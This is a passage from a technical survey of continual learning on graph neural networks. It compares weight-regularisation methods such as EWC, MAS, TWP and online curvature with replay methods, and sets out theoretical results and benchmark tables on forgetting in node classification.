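The table compares this with training without a penalty and training with a penalty of the same average strength that applies equally to both weights. The rise in task A's loss is the quadratic estimate $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i \theta_i^2$.

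| | $\theta_1$ | $\theta_2$ | Rise in loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 2 | 2 | 20.2 | 0 |
| Equal penalty | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 5.57 |
| EWC | 0.18 | 1.82 | 0.33 | 3.34 |

EWC does better than the equal penalty on both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues saw a similar pattern on images of handwritten digits, where each task shuffled the pixels differently. An equal penalty reduced forgetting, but the network could not learn the second task properly. With EWC it learned the second task and kept its performance on the first.

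The advantage depends on the new task having unimportant weights to use. If 34 earlier tasks each added 0.1 to the second weight's score, all with anchors at 0, the score would total 3.4 and the weight would stop at 0.45 instead of 1.82. On a long stream such as the 35 tasks of CoraFull, EWC can therefore lose plasticity even if no single task needs much of the network.

### Computing the Fisher information

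Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not describe how they computed $F$ and released no code, so later implementations vary. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compares the main ones:

- The exact version averages over all possible labels for each old example. It needs a gradient for every class, which would be 70 per node on CoraFull.
- The sampled version draws one label per example from the network's predictions.
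- The empirical version uses the true label. Chaudhry and colleagues recommended it as a cheap substitute, since a well-trained network's predictions should be close to the true labels.
- The batched version adds up the gradients of a whole mini-batch and then squares the sum. Two popular code libraries work this way. If one example has a gradient of +1 and another −1, they cancel and the weight looks unimportant.

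On Split CIFAR-10, an image dataset split into five tasks of two classes each, with task tags, accuracy was 84.9% with the exact version, 83.8% with the sampled one, 83.3% with the empirical one, 83.4% with the batched one and 69.5% without EWC. Computing the exact version on only 500 old images gave 84.6% and took no longer than the batched one. On the easier handwritten digits, all the versions scored about 99%, but the batched one needed a $\lambda$ orders of magnitude larger than the exact one. Copying $\lambda$ from another paper is therefore risky, and van de Ven advises against it.

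### Confident predictions and MAS

The empirical version has a further weakness, which Liu and Chang (2026), in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*, trace to the output layer. The gradient there contains the factor $p_k - y_k$, where $p_k$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ and $y_k$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the true class a probability of 0.6, the squared factor is 0.16. At 0.99 it is 0.0001. EWC computes its scores at the end of a task, when the network is confident about most of its training nodes, so weights that the task depends on can get scores near zero. The exact version averages over the possible labels, which gives a much larger value at 0.99, $p(1-p) = 0.0099$, but this also shrinks as confidence grows.

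Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, had already avoided the loss for this reason. Their method, MAS, scores a weight by how much the network's output changes when the weight changes:

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\left|\frac{\partial\, \lVert f(x_k; \theta)\rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i}\right|$$

Here $f(x_k; \theta)$ is the vector of outputs for input $x_k$. Its squared length is a single number, so each input needs one backward pass instead of one per class. The penalty is $\lambda \sum_i \Omega_i (\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$, as in EWC but with $\Omega$ in place of $F$.

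A network with a single weight $\theta = 2$ and output $\theta x$ correctly predicts 6 for the input $x = 3$. The loss and its gradient are both zero, so empirical EWC would leave the weight unprotected. MAS computes the gradient of the squared output $(\theta x)^2$, which is $2\theta x^2 = 36$, so it would protect the weight. Since this formula contains no labels, MAS can also use unlabelled nodes, which are nearly all of the nodes in the usual Cora setup.

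According to Liu and Chang, MAS has the opposite problem, which they call redundant protection: it protects weights that matter little to the prediction. Suppose the output scores for three classes are 6, 1 and −8. The third class has a probability of less than one in a million, so moderate changes to its score would not affect the prediction. But the squared length of the output depends most on the score with the largest absolute value, so MAS protects the weights that produce the −8 more than those that produce the 6.

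One fix for EWC reverses the sign of every output score while computing the importances. A confident correct prediction then looks like a confident mistake, so the gradient for the true class is large. The tests used 100 classes of ImageNet images, without task tags or stored images. When the first task had 50 classes and ten more tasks had five each, final accuracy was 5.8% for EWC, 13.7% for MAS and 58.9% for the corrected version. With 20 equal tasks, the figures were 5.3%, 11.5% and 17.2%. Graph benchmarks mostly use many equal tasks, so the second comparison better indicates how much the correction might help there.

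Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, explains the same fault more generally. Requiring the loss on each old example to stay the same, to a first approximation, gives the empirical Fisher penalty. The loss on an example the network fits well hardly changes at first, so that example contributes little to the penalty, although later training can still make the network forget it. Wiest divides each example's contribution by the squared size of its loss gradient at the output, so that all examples count about equally. On ImageNet-R, another image dataset, this raised accuracy by 2.0 points over EWC, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.9 to 3.1.

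### Keeping the outputs: LwF

Li and Hoiem (2016) proposed Learning without Forgetting (LwF) for images. It constrains the network's outputs but leaves the weights free to change, and it uses no importance scores.

Before training on a new task, LwF runs the new examples through the old network and records the probabilities that it gives to the old classes. It then trains the network on two losses at once, the ordinary one on the new labels and a second that keeps the outputs for the old classes close to the recorded ones:

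$$L = L_{\text{new}} - \lambda_o \sum_i y'_i \log \hat{y}'_i, \qquad y'_i = \frac{y_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j y_j^{1/T}}$$

Here $y_i$ is the recorded probability of old class $i$, and $\hat{y}'_i$ comes from the current network's probabilities by the same formula. The temperature $T$ gives small probabilities more influence. Li and Hoiem set it to 2, which turns recorded probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.25.

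LwF resembles joint training, but it replaces the old inputs with new ones and the old labels with the old model's predictions. Li and Hoiem warn that this may work poorly if the two tasks have very different inputs. On a citation network where the first task was physics and chemistry and the second is biology, LwF would record how the old model divides biology papers between physics and chemistry. Reproducing those predictions protects the classification of physics papers only to the extent that biology papers resemble them.

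### Topology-aware weight preserving

EWC and MAS do not separately account for how a GNN combines information from neighbouring nodes. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Graph Neural Networks* (Liu, Yang and Wang, 2021) adds this in topology-aware weight preserving (TWP), which gives every weight two scores after each task.

The first score is the size of the gradient of the task's loss with respect to the weight, $I^{\text{loss}}_m = |\partial L / \partial w_m|$. This gradient is zero at a minimum of the total loss, so the score is informative only if training stops short of the minimum or the code takes gradients over smaller sets of nodes. Liu and colleagues say that their method reduces to EWC when it uses only this score.

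The second score concerns the attention coefficients $e_{ij}$ of a GAT, which determine how much neighbour $j$ counts towards the representation of node $i$. TWP takes all the coefficients for the task's training nodes at a middle layer and computes the gradient of their sum of squares:

$$I^{\text{ts}}_m = \left|\frac{\partial}{\partial w_m} \sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} e_{ij}^2\right|$$

As in MAS, squaring and adding turns many numbers into one, so a weight scores highly if changing it would change the attention pattern. However, the sum of squares misses some changes. If a paper has three neighbours with coefficients of one third each, the sum is at its minimum for coefficients that add up to one, so its gradient is zero. A weight could shift attention from one neighbour to another and still get no score from that paper.

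TWP adds the two scores with separate multipliers and uses the total in a penalty like EWC's, with one term for each old task $n$:

$$I = \lambda_l I^{\text{loss}} + \lambda_t I^{\text{ts}}, \qquad L' = L_{\text{new}} + \sum_{n} \sum_m I_{n,m}\,(w_m - w^*_{n,m})^2$$

In their experiments $\lambda_l$ is always 10,000, and $\lambda_t$ is 100 or 10,000 depending on the dataset.

If every task marks many weights as important, later tasks have little room to learn. TWP therefore adds a sparsity term, $\beta \lVert I_{\text{new}} \rVert_1$, the sum of the current task's importance scores times a small constant $\beta$. Minimising this term favours solutions that depend on fewer weights. It requires second derivatives because the scores are themselves gradients.

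GCN and GIN have no attention coefficients, so TWP constructs some. It takes the dot product of each node's transformed features and the hyperbolic tangent of its neighbour's, $e_{ij} = (h_i W)^\top \tanh(h_j W)$, and normalises the results over the neighbours. TWP uses these coefficients only to compute importance, and the network still combines neighbours in its usual way. In a GCN, then, the second score protects the similarity between the transformed features of linked nodes. It cannot protect the aggregation factors, because the graph fixes them.

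Liu and colleagues tested what each part adds, using a GAT with task tags on CoraFull (nine tasks of five classes) and Amazon Computers, a network of products (five tasks of two classes). The last two columns give the performance mean (PM), or initial accuracy, calculated from their AP and AF.

| | CoraFull AP | CoraFull AF | Computers AP | Computers AF | CoraFull PM | Computers PM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
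| Loss score only | 86.9 | −6.4 | 94.5 | −4.6 | 92.6 | 98.2 |
| Both scores | 88.6 | −3.7 | 96.2 | −0.8 | 91.9 | 96.8 |
| Both scores and sparsity term | 89.0 | −3.3 | 97.3 | −0.6 | 91.9 | 97.8 |

Joint training reached 91.9% on CoraFull and 98.2% on Computers. On CoraFull, the topology score reduced forgetting by 2.7 points but lowered initial accuracy by about 0.7 points, for a net gain of 1.7 points. The sparsity term added another 0.4 points. Standard deviations over five runs were between 0.8 and 1.7 points, so the ordering on CoraFull is plausible, but the gain from the sparsity term could be noise. That term is meant to leave room for new tasks, but initial accuracy rose only on Computers. The full method also outperformed GEM on CoraFull.

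### What a penalty on weights leaves open

Liu and colleagues gave the model the task tag in their node classification experiments. Without it, a penalty on weights can fail to prevent forgetting, even with better importance scores. The output weights for biology and mathematics play no part in the first task, so they have little or no importance for it and the penalty barely restricts them. Training on biology and mathematics papers then raises the scores for those classes, and the data contain no physics papers to keep these scores low for physics papers. Suppose that after the first task a physics paper scores 5 for physics and 1 for chemistry. If its biology score reaches 7 during the second task, the model labels it biology, although its physics score is still 5.

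Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MAEM*, call this tendency to predict the newest classes recency bias. They argue that regularisation preserves old knowledge only approximately while training keeps adjusting a shared model to the new classes, so it cannot suppress the bias. In their experiments on CoraFull, LwF fails in the same way, and its accuracy on the earlier tasks falls rapidly as new classes arrive.

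Graphs add a second gap because the derivation of EWC assumes that old and new data are independent, and inter-task edges break that assumption. These edges also cause structural shift, which changes the representations of old nodes even if the weights stay the same. Another regularisation method, structural shift risk mitigation (SSRM), is designed to address this shift.

### Curvature at the current weights

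Yin, Sun and Wu (2025), in *Unbiased Online Curvature Approximation for Regularized Graph Continual Learning*, return to the Fisher information and change both where EWC computes it and how much of it EWC keeps. They begin with a general penalty on the distance between the current weights $\theta$ and the weights $\theta_t$ saved after each old task:

$$L(\theta) + \lambda \sum_t (\theta - \theta_t)^\top\, \mathcal{I}(\bar\theta)\, (\theta - \theta_t)$$

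Here $\mathcal{I}$ is the full Fisher matrix, and $\bar\theta$ is a point between $\theta_t$ and $\theta$. EWC is the special case that sets $\bar\theta = \theta_t$ and keeps only the diagonal of the empirical Fisher.

Dropping the matrix's off-diagonal entries can make the penalty too large or too small. Suppose an old prediction depends only on the sum of two weights, so that its gradient is $(1, 1)$. Raising one weight by 1 and lowering the other by 1 leaves the prediction unchanged, and the penalty is 0 with the full matrix but 2 with only the diagonal. Raising both by 1 changes the prediction, and the penalty is 4 with the full matrix but still 2 with only the diagonal.

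Yin and colleagues set $\bar\theta = \theta$, the current weights. They argue that weights trained on two classes carry no information about later classes, while the current weights reflect all the classes so far. The curvature should therefore be more informative at the current weights, especially when training has moved them far from the old ones.

The full Fisher matrix is too large to store, but the penalty does not need the matrix itself. For a single node with gradient $g$, the matrix is $g g^\top$, and the penalty reduces to $(g^\top(\theta - \theta_t))^2$, the square of one inner product. At each training step the method does the following:

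1. Pick a random node from the current batch and draw a label for it from the model's own predictions.
2. Compute the gradient $g$ of that label's log-probability and add it to a queue of up to 128 recent gradients.
3. Use the queued gradients to estimate the penalty, and add it to the classification loss.

After each task, the method averages the new weights equally with the previously saved ones and starts the next task from the result. It saves old weights but no Fisher matrices.

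The sampled nodes all belong to the current task, since the old ones are no longer available. The estimate of the Fisher matrix is therefore unbiased only for the new papers. It measures how much the predictions on mathematics papers would change if the weights went back to their old values, while EWC, though crude, measures how sensitive the predictions on the old physics papers are to changes in the weights. In this respect the method is closer to LwF than its derivation suggests.

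Yin and colleagues tested it without task tags or replay, using a two-layer GCN. They divided 45 classes of CoraFull into five tasks, 36 classes of Arxiv into six, and the 15 classes of Coauthor-CS, a network of researchers who have published together, into five. The table gives their AP, with PM again calculated from AP and AF.

| | CoraFull AP | CoraFull PM | Arxiv AP | Arxiv PM | Coauthor-CS AP | Coauthor-CS PM |
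|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC (true labels) | 18.2 | 87.7 | 11.0 | 71.4 | 19.8 | 96.4 |
| MAS | 18.3 | 85.5 | 10.8 | 69.3 | 46.3 | 95.7 |
| TWP | 18.0 | 87.9 | 11.1 | 71.5 | 21.3 | 96.3 |
| Online curvature | 46.9 | 53.9 | 12.5 | 14.1 | 34.6 | 82.7 |
| Online curvature, no averaging | 45.6 | 80.0 | 11.6 | 16.7 | 27.2 | 89.7 |

EWC and TWP learned each CoraFull task well and then forgot almost all of it. A model that classified the last of five tasks perfectly and got everything else wrong would score 20%. Switching EWC from true labels to sampled or predicted ones mattered in van de Ven's image experiments but barely changed its AP on CoraFull (17.8% and 18.1%).

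The online curvature method more than doubled AP on CoraFull, but its AF of −8.7, against −86.9 for EWC, overstates the gain because the model averaged only about 54% on each task just after learning it. Much of this low initial accuracy comes from averaging the weights. Without averaging, initial accuracy was 80% and forgetting −43.0, yet final accuracy was almost the same. On Arxiv, the method's AF of −1.9 means very little because initial accuracy was only about 14%, and its AP was no better than the best EWC variant's (12.5%). On Coauthor-CS, it beat EWC and TWP but finished well behind MAS.

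The comparison may also favour the new method somewhat. Yin and colleagues tuned its $\lambda$ but ran EWC and MAS with a fixed strength of 10,000, the kind of borrowed setting that van de Ven warns about. Tuning EWC and MAS better might narrow the gap, though the recency bias would remain.

Yin and colleagues do not report a joint-training score. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, joint training on CoraFull without task tags averaged 80.6% over all 70 classes, and choosing among 45 classes should be easier. The online curvature method's 46.9% is therefore probably more than 30 points below what the same network could reach if trained on all the data at once.

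## Theoretical results on why graph networks forget

A GNN can forget an old task for two reasons. Training on new tasks changes its weights, as in any neural network, and EWC tries to limit this change. On a growing graph, old nodes also gain neighbours. This changes the GNN's input for those nodes, so its predictions can become wrong even if its weights stay fixed. *Online Continual Graph Learning* (2025) calls this structural shift an additional source of "backward interference".

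### Forgetting with fixed weights

In *Towards Robust Graph Incremental Learning on Evolving Graphs*, Su, Zou and colleagues (2023) analyse structural shift in a random graph with two communities. Nodes link more often within a community than across, and each community has its own average feature. A simple GNN layer averages the features of a node's neighbours. They prove that the expected value of this average changes for every old node if the new nodes contain the two communities in a different proportion from the old nodes, even when the rules that generate features and edges stay the same.

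An invented example shows how much a new task can distort the neighbourhoods of earlier nodes. The first task has 180 physics papers and 20 biology papers. Two papers share an edge with probability 0.1 if they are in the same field and 0.05 if they are not. Each paper has one feature, which averages +1 in physics and −1 in biology. A typical physics paper then has about 18 physics neighbours and one biology neighbour, so its neighbourhood averages 17/19, or 0.89. If the second task adds 20 physics papers and 180 biology papers, the same paper has about 20 physics neighbours and 10 biology neighbours, and the average falls to 10/30, or 0.33.

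| | Average around a physics paper | Average around a biology paper | Thresholds that separate them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new papers | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.64 to 0.89 |
| After the new papers | 0.33 | −0.33 | −0.33 to 0.33 |

A network trained on the first task might put its threshold at 0.77 and label everything above it physics. Once the new papers arrive, both averages are below 0.77, so the network labels every old paper biology. Ignoring random variation, accuracy on the old task falls from 100% to 10% without any change in the weights.

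In the usual benchmarks, all new nodes belong to new classes, so an old node that gains an edge to one of them always has a smaller share of neighbours from its own class than before. Structural shift does not occur in benchmarks that remove edges between tasks.

Su and colleagues also separated the two causes on the Arxiv dataset, using task tags and a model with no protection against forgetting. They measured accuracy on task 1 after the nodes of task 2 had joined the graph but before the model trained on them. Accuracy had already dropped, and it dropped again after training.

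### When no learner can succeed

Su, Zou and Wu (2025), in *On the Limitation and Experience Replay for GNNs in Continual Learning*, ask whether any learning algorithm could cope with structural shift. In their model, the learner receives labelled old nodes in the old graph, labelled new nodes in the new graph, and unlabelled old nodes in the new graph. They define forgetting as the learner's error, after two tasks, in classifying the old nodes in the new graph. This measures final performance, as AP does, rather than a drop from an earlier score, as AF does.

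The proof first makes the problem easier by letting the learner use all its data in any order and scoring it only on the old nodes, so overwritten weights are no longer an obstacle. The remaining problem is domain adaptation, in which a learner trains on labelled examples from one distribution and must classify examples from another. Ben-David and colleagues proved in 2010 that this can be impossible if the distributions are too far apart.

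The distance in question depends on what the GNN can represent. For any two classifiers that it can represent, there is a region of inputs on which they disagree. The distance is twice the largest difference, over all such pairs, between the probabilities that the two distributions give to that region. If nothing limits this distance, Su, Zou and Wu show that for any $c > 0$ there is a two-task problem with these properties:

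- Some GNN has a combined error of at most $c$ on the old nodes in the old graph and in the new one.
- Every learning algorithm nevertheless has at least a one-in-two chance of returning a classifier with an error of 50% or more on the old nodes.

With two classes, a 50% error is no better than guessing.

This worst-case result shows that bad problems exist, but not that citation networks are among them. The proof also places no restrictions on the three distributions, so it does not show that the bad cases can arise when a graph grows by adding nodes, since an old node's new neighbourhood then contains its old one.

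The assumption that the learner has no labelled old nodes in the new graph matters most for comparing remedies. EWC and TWP satisfy it because they keep no labelled old nodes. Replay methods that store a fixed neighbourhood or vector, such as SSM and PDGNN, also satisfy it because they train on the old nodes as they were in the old graph. DSLR does not, because its stored nodes keep their labels and take part in message passing with their current neighbours. In the example above, one labelled physics paper with its new average of 0.33 would be enough to show that a threshold of 0.77 is too high. Su, Zou and Wu conclude that GNNs are a poor choice for networks that change rapidly, but their theorem supports this only for learners without labelled old nodes in the new graph.

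They also ran a synthetic test on two communities, with 300 nodes in each of two sessions. As they increased the difference in community balance between the sessions and added more edges between them, forgetting grew until the model was close to guessing. Because they chose the size of the shift, the test confirms the direction of the effect but provides little evidence of its size on real graphs.

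### A replay scheme with a guarantee

Su, Zou and Wu derive SEA-ER, the replay method that stores nodes so that every old node lies near a stored one. To build the buffer, it repeatedly adds the node farthest from those already chosen, counting distance in steps along the graph. They prove that

$$R(\text{unstored nodes}) \le R(\text{stored nodes}) + O(\alpha D)$$

where $R$ is the average loss, $D$ is the largest distance from an unstored node to its nearest stored one, and $\alpha$ measures how much the GNN distorts distances when it turns nodes into embeddings. The argument goes through the nearest stored node. If that node is close in the graph and $\alpha$ is small, the two embeddings are close. If the loss and the labels also change smoothly with the embedding, the two losses are close as well.

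The bound suits replay because training on the buffer directly lowers the first term on the right. A weight penalty has no stored nodes on which to measure that term. But the assumption that nearby nodes have similar classes is a strong one, since many linked papers in CoraFull belong to different classes. Su, Zou and Wu checked the distortion on GraphSAGE, another common GNN, and found that the average distance between embeddings grew almost linearly with distance in the graph. The bound requires this for every pair of nodes, and an average can hide exceptions.

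They tested SEA-ER with task tags and inter-task edges, using buffers of 5% of the training set. The table gives AP.

| | CoraFull | Arxiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | 61.4 | 59.2 | 68.6 |
| Replay of random nodes | 77.2 | 79.7 | 80.1 |
| ER-GNN | 89.0 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| SEA-ER, selection rule only | 89.1 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| SEA-ER, with reweighting | 91.7 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Joint training | 92.3 | 94.4 | 95.3 |

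The selection rule, which the bound supports, gained 0.2 to 2.5 points over ER-GNN, with standard deviations of about 1 to 2 points. The reweighting, which no theorem covers, gained another 2.5 to 4.4 points. It is not obvious why the reweighting works, because it gives more weight to stored nodes whose current representations resemble those from before the graph grew, while the test uses the graph after it has grown.

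### Penalising the shift in representations

SSRM, from Su and colleagues, starts from an upper bound on the error on old nodes:

$$R(\text{old}) \le R(\text{new}) + 2\,d(P_{\text{before}}, P_{\text{after}}) + d(P_{\text{before}}, P_{\text{new}}) + \lambda$$

$P_{\text{before}}$ and $P_{\text{after}}$ are the distributions of the old nodes' neighbourhoods before and after the graph grows, and $P_{\text{new}}$ is the distribution of the new nodes' neighbourhoods. The distance $d$ is the maximum mean discrepancy, which is the largest difference between a function's averages under two distributions, taken over a chosen family of smooth functions. $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that a single model can reach on old and new nodes. Because the bound is an upper bound, a large shift can cause forgetting but does not necessarily do so.

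The bound assumes that the same neighbourhood implies the same label before and after the graph grows. The physics and biology example breaks this assumption if the network uses only the average, because an average of 0.5 indicates biology in the first graph and physics in the second. A GNN that also uses the paper's own words would be less affected.

SSRM adds two penalties to the training loss. The first is the distance between old nodes' representations in the old graph and in the new one. The second is the distance between old nodes' representations in the old graph and those of the new nodes. The published pseudocode computes all of these with the current weights, so SSRM encourages weights that respond little to added neighbours but does not penalise changes to the weights themselves. A network that ignored neighbours altogether would reduce the first penalty to zero, which may be why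 too strong a penalty lowers accuracy.

Yuan and colleagues' survey lists SSRM under regularisation, but SSRM needs a sample of old nodes, though not their labels, to compute its penalties. Su and colleagues write that it should not be used alone, and they tested it on top of GEM, ER-GNN and TWP. GEM and ER-GNN already have a buffer that SSRM can use, but TWP has to start storing nodes. SSRM is best described as a penalty on representations that uses a replay buffer, so its results are not evidence for weight regularisation alone.

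With task tags and inter-task edges, SSRM raised AP by 0.6 to 4.7 points in all nine combinations of method and dataset, but not always by reducing forgetting. With TWP on Arxiv, AP rose from 86.6% to 88.5% even though AF worsened from −5.6 to −7.2, so accuracy just after learning each task must have risen from about 92% to 95%. Su and colleagues attribute this rise to better transfer from old tasks to new ones.

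It is also unclear which penalty helped. The main formula and the pseudocode swap which multiplier goes with which penalty, and one multiplier made almost no difference when the other was zero.

Some of the reference scores also look misplaced. The SSRM paper reports 94.4 ± 0.4 for joint training and an AF of −33.7 ± 3.3 for the bare model, both on CoraFull. The SEA-ER paper reports nearly the same four numbers for Arxiv. The columns in one of the tables may be swapped, so the differences between these two datasets are not reliable.

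### Classes that the model never sees together

As the previous section explained, without task tags, weight penalties also do not stop the biology scores of old physics papers from rising. Lesort, Stoian and Filliat (2019), in *Regularization Shortcomings for Continual Learning*, give an argument for this that does not depend on graphs. Their network scores each class by multiplying the input's features by that class's output vector. The biology vector does not exist during the first task, and the physics papers are unavailable during the second, so the learner can never compare the two scores on a physics paper and correct their order.

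A perfect penalty does not help, as their example with four points shows. The first task has points (−1, 1) and (1, 1), in classes 0 and 1, and training finds the output vectors (−1, 0) and (1, 0). These then stay frozen. The second task has points (0, −2) and (−3, −2), in classes 2 and 3, and training finds (1, 2) and (−1, 3). The scores are:

| Point | True class | Class 0 | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
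|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 1) | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| (0, −2) | 2 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −6 |
| (−3, −2) | 3 | 3 | −3 | −7 | −3 |

The model classifies all four points correctly when a task tag limits it to comparing scores within a task, but gets all four wrong without the tag. Joint training could separate the points, for instance by pointing each output vector at its own class's point. Training the second task's points against all four outputs could have corrected the predictions for those two points, but there would still have been no examples of the old ones.

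The same problem affects the features. If the first task is to tell white cats from black cats and the second is to tell white dogs from black dogs, the network can solve both by colour without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

Lesort and colleagues assume that each class appears in only one task, that each task has at least two classes, and that the penalty uses no stored data. Their claim that regularisation "can not" separate such classes is slightly too strong. They prove that the method cannot ensure the scores come out in the right order, but this may still happen by chance. The argument also depends on the biology output not existing during the first task. A network with all its outputs from the start could learn to give physics papers low biology scores without training on any biology papers, and a penalty might preserve that.

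The argument also applies to GNNs because they usually end in the same kind of output layer. Inter-task edges, however, weaken the assumption that old inputs are gone, because they bring in the features of old papers, though not their labels. A method could use these features to keep biology scores low on old papers, but EWC and TWP do not. Lesort and colleagues accept that a penalty preserves the old model's ability to tell physics from chemistry, but structural shift makes the problem worse for regularisation because it can destroy that ability even if the weights do not change.

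They tested the argument on three image datasets of ten classes each: handwritten digits, clothing and Japanese characters. Given the task tag, EWC and two other regularisation methods clearly beat fine-tuning. Without the tag, these methods did little better than fine-tuning, while replay of 100 images per class worked well in both settings. The tests without tags reused the strength of EWC's penalty from the tests with tags, so better tuning might have helped a little.

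### Perfect memory

Knoblauch, Husain and Diethe (2020), in *Optimal Continual Learning has Perfect Memory and is NP-hard*, treat a continual learner as a procedure that passes its weights and a store of any other information from one task to the next. The store holds importance scores in EWC, for example, and a buffer in replay. They call the learner optimal if, whichever tasks arrive, its weights always meet a chosen criterion on every task so far, such as an average loss below some limit.

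Each task then has a set of acceptable weights, and the learner has to stay where all the sets overlap. Suppose a model has one weight. Values from 0 to 10 work for task 1 and values from 6 to 14 work for task 2, so the learner picks 8, in the middle of the overlap from 6 to 10. If only values from 5 to 7 work for task 3, the learner must move. Moving to 6.5 would work for all three tasks, but 5.5 would fail task 2. If the learner has kept only the value 8, it cannot tell which of these moves is safe.

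Knoblauch and colleagues prove that an optimal learner must be able to reconstruct at least one member of every group of equivalent weights that is still acceptable, a property they call perfect memory. This does not always require storing all the data. In the one-weight example, the learner only needs to remember the numbers 6 and 10, but in a large network the boundary of the acceptable set can be extremely complicated.

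They use this result to explain why replay had done better than regularisation in image benchmarks. A penalty like EWC's approximates the acceptable set with a simple quadratic shape, which is often wrong. Replay approximates the old tasks themselves and trains on old and new together as one task. This explanation is plausible, but the theorem does not prove it. A buffer with one node per class also falls far short of perfect memory, and the theorem does not rank learners that lack perfect memory.

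The NP-hardness result does not favour either experience replay or weight regularisation. Knoblauch and colleagues illustrate it with a linear model whose error on every example must stay below a limit, but this example appears to be mistaken. Each requirement is a linear inequality, so a learner that has kept all the data can find suitable weights in polynomial time by linear programming. For neural networks, reaching a given error can be NP-hard even on a single task, with no earlier task to forget.

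The perfect-memory theorem also requires tasks varied enough that, for any group of equivalent weights, some sequence of tasks could single out that group. A benchmark such as CoraFull has a fixed stream of 35 related tasks, and a learner that handles only this stream may need to remember far less.

Graphs cause a deeper problem because the theorem assumes that an old task's acceptable set is fixed, but that set can change as the graph grows. In the physics and biology example, the acceptable thresholds run from 0.64 to 0.89 before the graph grows and from −0.33 to 0.33 afterwards. A learner that remembered the first set perfectly would still fail. It would need old labelled papers in their current neighbourhoods, or some other way to work out the new set.

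### How large the effects are

None of these results predicts how many points of accuracy a GNN will lose on a given graph. Some theory for neural networks in general comes closer, at least for forgetting caused by changes in the weights. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) relates forgetting to the number of examples in later tasks, the width of the hidden layer and early stopping. It identifies conditions under which a network trained by plain gradient descent, with no protection against forgetting, forgets arbitrarily little, so changing the weights does not always cause serious forgetting.

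*Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) bounds forgetting without assuming a particular architecture. It tracks how changes to individual training examples affect later training. The experiments use images. On a graph, changing one node also changes the inputs of its neighbours, so the analysis would need to be extended to cover GNNs.

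Worst-case bounds can also be very far from practice. Su, Zou and Wu show that even with a small shift and a sufficiently expressive GNN, some problems are unlearnable if the total number of examples is below

$$\sqrt{(1 - 2(\epsilon + \delta))\,(\alpha + 1)^d}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is the permitted error, $\delta$ is the permitted chance of failure, $d$ is the dimension of the input and $\alpha$ now limits how sharply labels can change between similar inputs. For Cora, with $d = 1{,}433$, $\alpha = 1$ and $\epsilon = \delta = 0.05$, the formula gives more than $10^{215}$ examples. Kipf and Welling trained their GCN on 140 labelled papers.

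When the model has the task tag, the argument that relies on classes never being seen together no longer applies, and no theorem here implies that replay must outperform a weight penalty. Experiments are needed to compare the two methods in that setting and to measure how much inter-task edges matter on real graphs.

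## Benchmark experiments in which the model is told the task

Telling the model the task removes the bias towards recently learned classes that makes weight penalties fail in the class-incremental setting, so these experiments are the most favourable comparison with replay for EWC and similar methods. They measure whether the shared layers still separate the classes within each old task, but not whether the model can distinguish classes from different tasks, such as physics and biology.

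The scores also have a high floor, about 50% for tasks of two classes and 20% for tasks of five.

### The two studies of 2021

ER-GNN and TWP appeared at the same conference in 2021, and neither paper tested the other's method.

Zhou and Cao built three two-class tasks each from Cora and Citeseer, and eight five-class tasks from Reddit. Their GAT replayed one stored node per class. The table gives forgetting in points, averaged over ten runs. The mean-of-feature and coverage rows use distances between embeddings, which worked slightly better than distances between raw features.

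| | Cora | Citeseer | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAT without protection | 30.8 | 25.1 | 35.0 |
| Replay, random nodes | 29.2 | 23.7 | 32.8 |
| Replay, mean of feature | 21.9 | 17.8 | 23.5 |
| Replay, coverage maximisation | 21.0 | 17.9 | 23.2 |
| Replay, influence maximisation | 21.1 | 17.1 | 23.1 |

Replaying one well-chosen node per class removed about a third of the forgetting, while replaying a random node removed very little. The performance mean hardly changed, so replay did not make the GAT worse at learning new tasks. On Cora, final accuracy rose from about 74% to between 80% and 82%, by the same rough formula as before. The three selection rules were within a point of each other on every dataset. Influence maximisation, the rule that relies on test labels, had no clear advantage, so the label leak did not produce the main result.

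Storing more nodes reduced forgetting further, and forgetting disappeared when all 20 labelled nodes per class were stored. Replay also reduced forgetting in the other two GNNs that Zhou and Cao tried, though by a little less. On Cora, forgetting fell from 33.9 points to between 25 and 26 with SGC, and from 33.8 to between 27 and 28 with GIN.

On graphs, Zhou and Cao compared replay only with models that had no protection against forgetting. They compared it with EWC only in a side experiment on images of handwritten digits, using an ordinary fully connected network and 23 tasks, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Forgetting was 0.29 with no protection, 0.22 with EWC, 0.18 with GEM and 0.14 with replay. They concluded that a buffer works better than a weight penalty. The experiment is weak evidence for graphs because stored digits, unlike stored nodes, cannot be missing their neighbours,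 and because they reported only forgetting.

Liu and colleagues, who proposed TWP, compared the two families on graphs, with GEM as the only method that stores data. On CoraFull they used nine tasks of five classes each. The table leaves out GIN's forgetting because the published column is identical to GAT's in every row except GEM's.

| CoraFull | GAT AP | GAT AF | GCN AP | GCN AF | GIN AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
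| Fine-tuning | 51.6 | −46.1 | 34.0 | −63.3 | 30.9 |
| GEM | 84.4 | −4.2 | 80.5 | −5.5 | 78.0 |
| EWC | 86.9 | −6.4 | 84.5 | −7.1 | 68.9 |
| MAS | 84.1 | −8.6 | 86.1 | −4.8 | 73.7 |
| TWP | 89.0 | −3.3 | 87.8 | −2.9 | 78.4 |
| Joint training | 91.9 | | 88.6 | | 83.5 |

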